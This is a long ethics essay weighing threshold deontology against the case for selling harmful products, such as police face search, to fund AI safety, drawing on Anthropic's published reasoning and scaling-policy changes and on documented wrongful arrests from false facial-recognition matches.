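The constraint applies to the face-search company only if selling to the police infringes the rights of the people they jail, and if rights protect against harms that are only probable. Both assumptions are disputed. If both hold, the company must stop selling on its current terms, even if continuing would save 8,000 or 8 million lives in expectation, or would stop another firm from putting a hundred innocent people in jail.

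The constraint permits most safety work. The company can test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and pay for the tests with donations, grants or products that wrong nobody, such as face recognition for people who want to unlock their own phones. It can campaign for laws against reckless development, and a government can shut down a developer that threatens the public, because the constraint does not protect those who threaten innocent people. The company can choose the permissible project with the highest expected value. A believer in side constraints can therefore agree with Greaves and MacAskill that reducing extinction risk is the best use of a donation.

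These sources of money may bring in less than the police contracts did. The research would then shrink, and some people it would have saved might die. Anyone who accepts the constraint has to accept that risk when 8,000 expected lives are at stake. But suppose the auditors found that the police contracts were the only way to prevent certain extinction, in which the ten would die along with everyone else. An absolutist would still tell the company not to sell, but neither Woollard's argument nor Kamm's requires that answer.

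## The middle view: constraints that give way when enough is at stake

Most people who believe in constraints are less strict than Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Many are threshold deontologists, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, switch to consequentialist reasoning once the consequences are dire enough.

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, gives two cases that make the view attractive. Leona, a surgeon, could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Janik could stop nuclear bombs from killing everyone between Washington and Boston, but only by killing an innocent bystander, because the device that disarms the bombs is hidden inside the bystander's body. A threshold deontologist can forbid the first killing and permit the second, while an absolutist forbids both.

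On the usual version of this view, one may harm a person only if doing so prevents at least *k* comparable harms. Suppose that *k* is 1,000 for a killing, so that one may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. Nobody has shown that 1,000 is the right number. Thomas Nagel once suggested fifty, as an example.

### Fixed and sliding thresholds

If the threshold were fixed at 1,000 lives for every constraint, it would be wrong to lie even to save 999 people. Most threshold deontologists would therefore let the threshold rise with the seriousness of the wrong. On such a sliding scale, saving ten people might justify jailing an innocent person but not killing one.

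The threshold also has to take account of the number of victims. The simplest way is to multiply, so that if one wrongful jailing requires saving ten lives, two hundred require saving 2,000. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, shows that multiplying can go wrong. We might accept killing ten innocent people only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to one. But the same ratio would forbid killing 10 million people to save a human race of 7 billion, because it would require saving 10 billion. Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose using mathematical functions to work out when a constraint gives way, and such functions need not be linear. Wonnell doubts that any function can capture moral judgments that change abruptly from one kind of case to another.

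A sliding scale also brings threshold deontology close to consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the sliding-scale version may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on the harm an agent does herself. In the face-search case, if justifying each jailing requires saving ten lives, the company compares the 8,000 lives it expects to save with the 2,000 required. This is the earlier expected-value calculation with each jailing counted as ten deaths.

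Johnson thinks the difference lies in what the agent should feel and do afterwards. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars, while Janik saves 10,001 by killing one. We would admire Claudia for being delighted, but we would worry about Janik if he were. Johnson thinks Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, which includes guilt and a sense that he should make amends, but not the belief that he should have acted otherwise. The constraint still has some force in Janik's case, although it no longer forbids the killing.

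This is close to what Thomson thought people owe when they justifiably infringe a right. A simple consequentialist would say the face-search company should compensate the people in jail only if the money would do more good there than in research.

### Adding probability

Janik knows that killing the bystander will save everyone, but the face-search company has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. The obvious way to extend the rule to uncertain cases is to compare the threshold with the expected number of lives saved. The table does this for the 8 billion people now alive.

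| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | One killing (needs 1,000) | One jailing (needs 10) | Two hundred jailings (needs 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| One in 100 million | 80 | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| One in a billion | 8 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the top row, the company may even kill an innocent person for research that has a 99.9999% chance of making no difference. Many people who would let Janik kill the bystander would not accept that.

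The table is also hard to use, because nobody can measure reductions like these to within a factor of 100, and the threshold for two hundred jailings lies between 80 and 8,000 expected lives. For a single killing, Nagel's fifty lives and 1,000 differ by a factor of twenty, so the uncertainty about the benefit exceeds much of the disagreement about *k*.

What the company may do then depends on how it handles its uncertainty. If it thinks 8,000 and 80 equally likely, it can average them to get 4,040 expected lives, which is more than the 2,000 it needs. A more cautious deontologist would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to violate the constraint. In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Cook (2017) quotes Nagel, who would keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". The company's case may be weighty, but it is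 far from certain. The cautious approach seems to fit the purpose of a constraint better, because averaging lets a company pass the threshold just by taking an optimistic guess seriously.

If future generations count, the rule protects almost no one. Bostrom's estimate, which Thorstad criticised, implies about 10¹⁶ future people, so reducing the risk by one in 10¹³ saves 1,000 expected lives, which is enough to justify a killing under the rule. At Kosonen's rate of $1 billion for a reduction of one in 100,000, that reduction costs $10. A robber could kill someone for the $10 in their wallet, donate it to AI safety research, and meet the threshold. Raising *k* to a million lives would only raise the price to $10,000.

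### Three repairs

A threshold deontologist could require that the act will probably prevent the catastrophe. Janik could still kill the bystander, but neither the robber nor the face-search company would come close to qualifying. However, large differences in what is at stake would then stop mattering. If "probably" means more than half, the rule permits killing one person for a 51% chance of saving 1,000 (510 expected lives) but forbids it for a 49% chance of saving 8 billion (3.9 billion expected lives). A lower cutoff, such as 10%, creates the same problem for chances just above and below it.

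The requirement also gives the wrong result when many people each make a small contribution. Suppose that each operator in Kosonen's asteroid example had to take a neighbour's generator without permission to fire. No single operator would be likely to save the world, so the requirement would forbid all of them from taking the generators.

Another repair is to refuse to add up many people's small chances of benefiting. The research lowers each person's risk of death by only one in a million, which is very little compared with what a wrongly jailed man loses. Samantha Brennan has proposed conditions on thresholds that could support this refusal. According to Cook, her conditions require that each person who benefits have at least some minimum at stake, and that at least one have as much at stake as the victim. If we measure people's stakes by how much the research changes their chance of dying,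 nobody who benefits has enough at stake to count.

But suppose a contaminated medicine will certainly kill 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and nobody can tell which ones. Each person again faces a one-in-a-million risk, so someone who refuses to add up small chances would have to give 8,000 certain deaths no weight. Cook has another objection to Brennan's conditions. Under them, saving a million people's thumbs cannot justify removing one person's arm, because no single thumb matters as much as an arm. But if removing the arm would also save one other person's arm, all the thumbs count.

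One could avoid the medicine problem by ignoring the chance that the research saves anyone if that chance is small enough. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) shows that the results then depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. Boris and Doris are military commanders who each want to test a missile, and each ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Boris's missile has a 0.4% chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians inside, so he may not fire. Doris's missile also has a 0.4% chance of hitting civilians, but that chance is split evenly between a building with 99 inside and another with 101. Each possibility has a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and fires.

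Barrington's commanders ignore small chances of doing harm, but ignoring small chances of preventing harm can cause the same problem. A company could describe its research as having one chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, or as having a smaller chance of preventing each of twenty kinds of catastrophe, and its choice of description could determine whether the benefit counted. Barrington also points out that someone who ignores small probabilities treats a small risk the same as a much smaller one. If one in a million is below the cutoff, the company has no reason to prefer research with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe to research with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

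The last repair is to count only people who will exist whatever the company does. Johnson's account gives this some support, because it bases the threshold on respect for the people a choice affects. She thinks, for example, that the value of a tree species in itself could not justify breaking someone's finger, although the harm to people from losing the species might. One could say something similar about people who will never be born. The robber's ten dollars would then fall far short of the threshold, because at Kosonen's rate saving 1,000 people now alive costs about $12.5 million.

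However, this repair would also give us almost no reason to prevent an extinction that hurt nobody alive, such as one in which people stopped being able to have children. It would even exclude many people who will be killed, because large changes in technology and policy affect who meets whom and when they have children. Most people alive in 150 years may be people who would not have existed if companies had chosen differently. An AI catastrophe at that time could kill billions of people, few of whom would count. The repair also doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the benefit to people now alive, since the figures of 8,000 and 80 already covered only them.

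Most people would let Janik act because he can stop the bombs, and of the three, the requirement of probable success fits best with that reason. That requirement would also make threshold deontology almost as strict as absolutism for AI companies, since hardly any company could show that its own research will probably prevent extinction.

### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Some critics think thresholds are a problem even without probability, because nothing can explain why a threshold is at one number and not another. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, criticizes Michael Moore, who called himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. According to Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Alexander worries that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that the thresholds have nothing to do with the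 rest of their theory.

Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder an innocent person. Call murdering one person to save one hostage Act 1, murdering one to save two Act 2, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible, so it seems the murder must become permissible at some number in between. But there seems to be no reason for that number to be 57 instead of 56, and the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

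The usual reply is that the boundary is vague, like the one between red and orange. Ellis answers that a vague range needs a justification as much as a precise number does. If nobody can say why the change happens at 57, nobody can say why it happens roughly between 50 and 60 either. People's agreement settles where the range is for colours, but it can't do so in morality, because a person has to be able to judge that her whole society is wrong.

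Ellis traces the problem to the lack of a common scale. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself and not because of its results, so it is unclear how any quantity of results could outweigh it. Speed limits, by contrast, exist to protect life, so a driver who breaks one to get a heart attack patient to hospital is appealing to the limit's own purpose.

Hurd replies that deontologists already compare constraints with consequences even below the threshold. Leona may not kill one patient to save five because her obligation not to kill is more stringent than her obligation to save, and Janik may kill because in that case the obligation to save is more stringent. The same principle explains both cases, which is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc. But it does not give us a number for the threshold. Hurd acknowledges that this would require a way to measure stringency that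 does not assume the answer.

Johnson argues that the same respect for persons that supports constraints also supports thresholds. Respecting people means not harming them, but also taking them into account when our choices affect them. If no number of people in danger could change Janik's decision, he is not really taking them into account. Kamm's idea of inviolability concerns when others may harm a person. Johnson pairs it with Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's idea of unignorability, which concerns when others may leave a person to be harmed. A threshold makes people somewhat less inviolable but harder to ignore. An absolutist can answer that a judge may listen carefully to a plea and still always reject it. Johnson's argument explains why there might be a threshold, but to locate it, she relies on adjusting our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together.

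Cook does try to locate the threshold. He agrees with Ellis that there is no common scale, but thinks we can do without one. He takes the threshold to be a range, perhaps from Act 50 to Act 100. One must not murder below the range, may either murder or refrain within it, and must murder above it. He would find the ends of the range by averaging people's considered judgments, and he thinks different cultures may have different ranges.

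Alexander says that even if almost everyone's intuitions favoured a threshold of 56, we would need a deeper explanation of why those intuitions should decide the matter. Cook answers that threshold deontology is only meant to organise common sense, and so needs none. That would be little comfort to someone police jailed because of a false match. If the company sells in several countries, it might also be permitted to put innocent people in jail in one country but not in its neighbour, because average opinion differs between the two. People's judgments about hostages may also be a very poor guide to research with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction.

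Ellis prefers to treat morality more like law. Legislators often have to pick an exact number within a sensible range, as they do with speed limits, and people accept that the choice is arbitrary. This approach suits the face-search case better than Cook's averaging does, because a legislature could fix *k* in advance, which would at least stop the company from choosing it after seeing its own estimate. It would not remove the danger of abuse, because governments, as Wonnell warns, can also exploit the freedom to decide which acts are constrained and when the constraints give way.

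### One act or a whole programme

A company that knew the right threshold would still have to decide whether to apply it to each contract, each year of sales, or the whole twenty years. If the research saves 400 expected lives a year, it saves 8,000 over twenty years. A fixed threshold of 1,000 lives would then permit the sales if the company judges all twenty years together, but not if it judges each year separately.

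*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer, 2009) argues that whether behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether we count it as one action or several. Huemer imagines two prisoners whom others are unjustly torturing with electric currents. Mary cannot stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. One raises the first prisoner's current and lowers the second's by twice as much, and the other does the reverse. If she turns both, both prisoners suffer less. Yet each turn on its own increases one prisoner's torture to help the other, which most deontologists forbid. Huemer concludes that consequentialism gives the most natural solution. Unlike Mary's prisoners, the people whom police jail because of false matches do not benefit overall from what the company does.

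A threshold that rises in strict proportion to the number of victims avoids the problem with the yearly sales. Ten jailings a year would require saving 100 lives, and two hundred would require saving 2,000, so the company meets the threshold whether its sales are counted by year or all together. But this is the kind of threshold that would forbid killing 10 million people to save 7 billion. A threshold deontologist who avoids Wonnell's result by making the threshold rise less than proportionally has to say what counts as one act.

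A case from Alexander suggests looking at the whole programme. Suppose the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 100 lives, and a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so the police must apparently stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook, who retells the case, replies that the torture is a single process, which the 100 lives justify from start to finish. He adds that if the terrorist stopped talking after revealing where 50 hostages were, the torture would never have been permissible.

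Cook's last point would put the company in an impossible position, because its research will most likely make no difference to whether humanity survives, and people may never find out whether it did. The company has to rely on what it can reasonably expect when it signs the contracts.

Judging a policy only as a whole also makes it too easy to justify one that runs for a long time. A practice that kills innocent people but saves ten more lives a year than it takes would reach a fixed threshold of 1,000 net lives saved after a century, without ever preventing a disaster. In a related legal debate about the death penalty, Sunstein and Vermeule suggested that the state may be obliged to execute murderers if executions deter enough murders. Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* that accepting threshold deontology doesn't commit anyone to this, even if someone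 proves that executions deter many murders.

A company could also get needless harm approved by including it in a large programme. The face-search programme must save 2,000 lives in expectation to meet the threshold, and the company believes it will save 8,000. Suppose the company adds a contract with a careless police force that will jail another hundred innocent people, and spends none of the money from it on research. The programme must now save 3,000 lives and still passes, although the new contract saves nobody. To prevent this, the threshold must apply to each part the company could drop, as well as to the whole programme. The company would then need to know how many lives each police contract saves, but it cannot tell whether all the contracts together save 8,000 or 80.

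## The developers' case that harmful products buy influence over safety

So far, the face-search company's research is the only benefit that has been weighed against the jailings. Some developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, say that a careful company with a successful product can also reduce the danger from systems it did not build, by changing how its rivals build AI and what governments require.

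Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known company to argue this. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic gave an early statement of its reasoning in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Together with what its leaders have written since, the argument has four steps:

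1. Other developers will build powerful AI even if careful ones refuse to.
2. Safety researchers need frontier models to work on.
3. Frontier models are so expensive that a developer has to sell products to pay for them.
4. A careful company at the frontier improves what rivals and governments do.

*Core Views* mainly defends the second step. It argues that researchers learn fastest by working closely with what they study, and that large models differ in kind from small ones, so work on small models may miss the worst dangers. Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since research on frontier models could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying outdated systems. One reader asked why Anthropic had released Claude publicly, since this seemed likely to intensify the race, and said Anthropic should state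 explicitly if the aim was to fund safety research.

The plan's benefit depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If it is easy, a catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic wrote that if it is close to impossible, its role is to gather evidence of that and "sound the alarm" so that others can prevent the development of dangerous systems. Its research matters most in the intermediate cases. Anthropic said it should act as if the worst case might be true until it had enough evidence against it.

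Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gives the latest version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and calls the fourth step a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field, and adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a developer can give up some revenue without losing all of its influence, and Amodei says Anthropic has often done this.

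### Two people who act on the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this reasoning but thinks nobody should be in a position to need it. In November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, he published a post explaining why he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part. He wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive.

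Carlsmith does not think the benefits of AI currently justify the danger. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it instead, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try. He denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down on its own. Frontier companies are well placed to develop good tests for danger, share evidence of it and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

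Carlsmith adds that his own work there could do good even if the company does harm overall. This defends an employee better than it defends the company, which is responsible for everything it sells. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company, since he could lose a great deal of money if he concluded that a model was unsafe to release. Carlsmith had already acknowledged that risk and planned to manage his finances so that he could leave.

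Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to money. His policy is, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He says prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, so his refusal to invest would hardly slow them, and that he gives more when he is richer. The policy is also a hedge: if AI advances quickly, his shares should gain value just when safety work is most needed. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly because a stake might bias him. Tallinn says the worry about signalling made him hesitate too.

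Tallinn also accepts that a criticism based on functional decision theory is fair. The theory tells people to choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. If every investor who fears AI refused to invest, it might make a difference, even though one investor's refusal may not. Kosonen's asteroid example made the same point about small contributions.

### Whether someone else will build it

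Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that developers can build AI safely more than he argues for it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Companies develop technology in whatever direction is profitable, and regulation changes what is profitable. This is compatible with the claim that one company's withdrawal would achieve little, but it implies that companies and governments could together change how AI develops.

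Amodei has moved some way towards that view. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits with help from their governments, and those governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. If companies and governments can do that, they partly control the pace of AI, so a company that says "someone else will build it" has to show that it is trying to get everyone to slow down.

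Developers could agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The developers would also need a measure of ability that none of them could easily game.

An agreement of this kind, if it worked, would weaken the case for selling harmful products. A developer that gives up a profitable product may fall behind a less careful rival. If the rival also had to stop at the limit, falling behind would matter less. But such an agreement is only a possibility, and Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself.

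### What the revenue pays for

Anthropic's finances support the third step, at least for the company as a whole. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the three months to September 2026. The operating loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term deals for computing power, and also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Donors seem very unlikely to cover costs this large.

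However, a company that needs revenue may not need every product it sells. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A product that earned 1% of Anthropic's revenue would bring in $170 million a quarter, about a thousandth of that sum. If such a product led to innocent people being jailed, Anthropic could drop it and still pay for all of its safety research.

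Only a small part of the research appears to be about safety. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and safety's share of the budget could be higher if safety research depends more on staff than on computers. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to the risks of AI.

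The face-search company, by contrast, spends all its profits on safety research. If it spent only 6% of them that way and the benefit fell in proportion, the research would save 480 expected lives instead of 8,000. Someone who counts each of the two hundred jailings as one death would still let the company sell, but a threshold deontologist who requires 2,000 lives for two hundred jailings would not. Developers who spend their money as Anthropic does therefore depend heavily on the fourth step.

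### Whether rivals follow a careful company

Anthropic's best-known safety practice was its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 in February, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that it dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one.

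The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the policy change, for which its author takes significant responsibility. The policy had always stated that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing whatever other developers did, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

The escape clause makes the revision look less like a broken promise, but it poses a problem for the fourth step. Anthropic would have had less reason to withdraw its promise to pause if rivals had followed its example and made one too.

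Other practices may spread better. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and he says that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Karpf says that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's plan. It is too early to know how many companies will give evaluators this access, or whether those that do would have done so without Anthropic.

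Critics also accuse Anthropic of racing. They say Amodei led early investors to believe the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it pushed the frontier in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus. Some employees have answered that the company never explicitly committed to holding back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI. Amodei had written in September that recursive self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed a legal speed limit on it.

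On the November day when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that they included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

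Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe what the AI industry would be like without Anthropic. Outside evaluators can check whether the company follows its own rules, but not whether its existence makes the world safer. This makes it easy for the company to deceive itself. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively.

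Anthropic has given other people some power over its decisions. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of its directors. But the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz points out that they and the employees can overrule the trust. No one in this arrangement represents people harmed by the company's products.

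### Scott Alexander's test

Even if all four steps are true, there may be a constraint against supporting a company that could kill everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who criticised thresholds) looks for a way to tell whether such a constraint exists. Deontological bars are constraints like the rule against assassinating an elected leader. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked people whether they would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their average colleague. Taking the job would have good consequences, as supporting the least reckless AI company might, but it still seems wrong.

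Scott Alexander first considers the rule that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works. This rule forbids assassination, and it lets Ukraine keep an army because other countries have them. But it would also let him spread misinformation on his blog for a good cause, since many people online already do. He therefore adopts a stricter rule, that one should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that keeping it means losing to opponents who ignore it. This still lets Ukraine keep its army, since it would lose a war without one, but it forbids the misinformation, since an honest blogger can survive among dishonest ones.

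He concludes that supporters of AI companies are not violating a norm, because the companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and any norm against supporting them has therefore collapsed. He admits that the same reasoning would allow someone to take the camp guard's job.

The reasoning leads to that result because it relies on the first rule, which he had already found too weak. The stricter rule seems to forbid the guard's job, because refusing it does not mean losing to anyone. The stricter rule would permit supporting an AI company only if holding back meant losing to more reckless developers, so the supporter still has to show that someone else would build the technology.

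Scott Alexander also cannot say how much a person must stand to lose before the exception applies. He thinks losing 10% of his subscribers would not justify misinformation, but he does not know what number would, or whether any could. Ellis's objection to thresholds applies here too. If a face-search company says it must sell on its current terms because its competitors do, it would have to say how much business it would otherwise lose, and why that loss is enough to justify those terms.

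One reply to Scott Alexander is that whether someone breaks a moral rule depends on what they believe. On this view, working for a dangerous company is forbidden only if one thinks the company is likely to cause great harm. If an employee wrongly thinks it is safe, critics should call the employee mistaken, not accuse them of breaking the rule. An optimist at Anthropic would then not be breaking the rule, while Carlsmith, who takes the danger more seriously, would be more open to that accusation.

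Beliefs affect how much we blame people, but this version rewards anyone who avoids learning about a risk. It would not help the face-search company, which already expects police to jail ten innocent people a year.

### People whom products harm now

Most of this debate is about catastrophe. Carlsmith and Scott Alexander ask whether someone may support a company that might kill everyone, but they don't ask whether the company may sell a product that puts an innocent person in jail. *Core Views* mentions bias and unreliability in existing models, but partly as early signs of problems that more capable systems may have.

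The claim that someone else would do it anyway is weaker for present harms. If a reckless developer would otherwise cause human extinction, everyone faces that danger whether or not a careful company also develops AI. But if another vendor had sold face search to the police instead of this company, its product might have made different mistakes, and some of the ten people in jail might be free.

The influence argument also supports being at the frontier more than it supports selling any particular product. Suppose the face-search company also builds frontier models and persuades its rivals to test theirs more carefully. The rivals listen because its models are good and it has a reputation for care, and the police contracts contribute to neither. Rivals that copy the company may copy the contracts too. By Amodei's account of how influence spreads, the company might gain some influence by refusing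 to sell to any police force that makes arrests on a face match alone, because its recruits could tell other companies that they had joined because of the refusal.

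## Whether the vendor, or only the user, wrongs the person harmed

The face-search company can answer every objection so far by saying that it jails nobody, since police decide whom to arrest and judges sign the warrants. If only the police wrong the ten innocent people, no constraint forbids the company from selling. Whether that answer works depends on what happens between the search and the arrest.

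### From photograph to arrest

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over an arrest that followed a false match. His *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how a face search works. An operator uploads a photograph of the unknown suspect, often a frame from a surveillance camera. The software turns the face into a template, a numerical code for its features, and scores its similarity to the template of every face in a database. It then returns the most similar faces as a ranked list, which may include dozens or even hundreds of people.

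An analyst or officer then picks a candidate from the list. Police often show a witness a set of photographs that includes one of the candidate, and cite the witness's choice when applying for an arrest warrant.

A witness who picks the software's candidate from a set of photographs gives only limited support to the match. The software picked the candidate because he looks like the culprit, and the police picked the other photographs because they look like the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore usually resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the set does, and a witness who chooses him repeats the software's mistake. Dillon's lawyers count fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked out the wrong person in this way.

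The true number may be higher, because police do not always reveal that they used a face search.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance

A sergeant told the officer investigating Dillon that a search had found a "93% match". The score measures only how close two templates are, though it sounds like a 93% chance that Dillon was the culprit. The chance of a correct identification also depends on how many other people would score as high.

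The Florida database known as FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one stranger's photograph in a million would score 93 or more against the suspect's. A search of the whole database would then give about 38 innocent people a score that high. If the culprit is in the database and also scores that high, a person picked at random from the roughly forty high scorers has about a 2.5% chance of being him, and if he is not in the database, the chance is zero.

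With a database of 10,000 photographs, the same software would produce a false match at that level in only one search in a hundred. A score of 93 would then be strong evidence, provided the culprit was likely to be in the database.

Picking the highest score improves the odds less when the photograph is poor. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant searched with phone pictures an officer had taken of a screen showing the surveillance video.

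The risk of a false match also varies between groups. The ACLU, the civil liberties group representing Dillon, who is white, says in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that tests have repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour, women, older people and young people. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, most algorithms have shown bias in tests by the US standards agency NIST, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups.

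Police do not always use the best algorithms. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the national police database's search tool, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold for reporting a match, the tool's false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A vendor can measure such differences before selling the product, but an officer cannot see them in a single list of candidates.

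### Four arrests and who answered for them

Dillon became a suspect after a man tried to lure a young girl away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. According to his complaint, the investigating officer knew that the restaurant's manager had said the man was a regular customer, that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and that licence plate readers had not recorded his vehicles in the county around that date. The officer left all of this out of the warrant application. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

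He is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. His original complaint, filed in June 2026, also named the Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs FACES, but his amended complaint omits it. Idemia, the company whose algorithms FACES uses, is not a defendant.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, went to jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. According to the police timeline in Coen (2026), *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, she was arrested on 14 July 2025 and released 162 days later, on 23 December. Her complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), gives her release date as Christmas Eve, and many reports round her time in jail to six months. She spent part of that time in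 jail in Tennessee while authorities there resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

The match came from police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo, who use Clearview AI's software, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). They had searched for the face on a fake identity card the suspect had used. Fargo's police chief explains in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the surveillance photographs. A fake card may not show its carrier's face, so even a correct match could have led police to the wrong woman. West Fargo's police charged nobody over the fraud in their own city because they thought the evidence was too weak.

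Lipps is suing the City of Fargo and a detective, but not Clearview, for $10 million. The police chief apologised for any damage to the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

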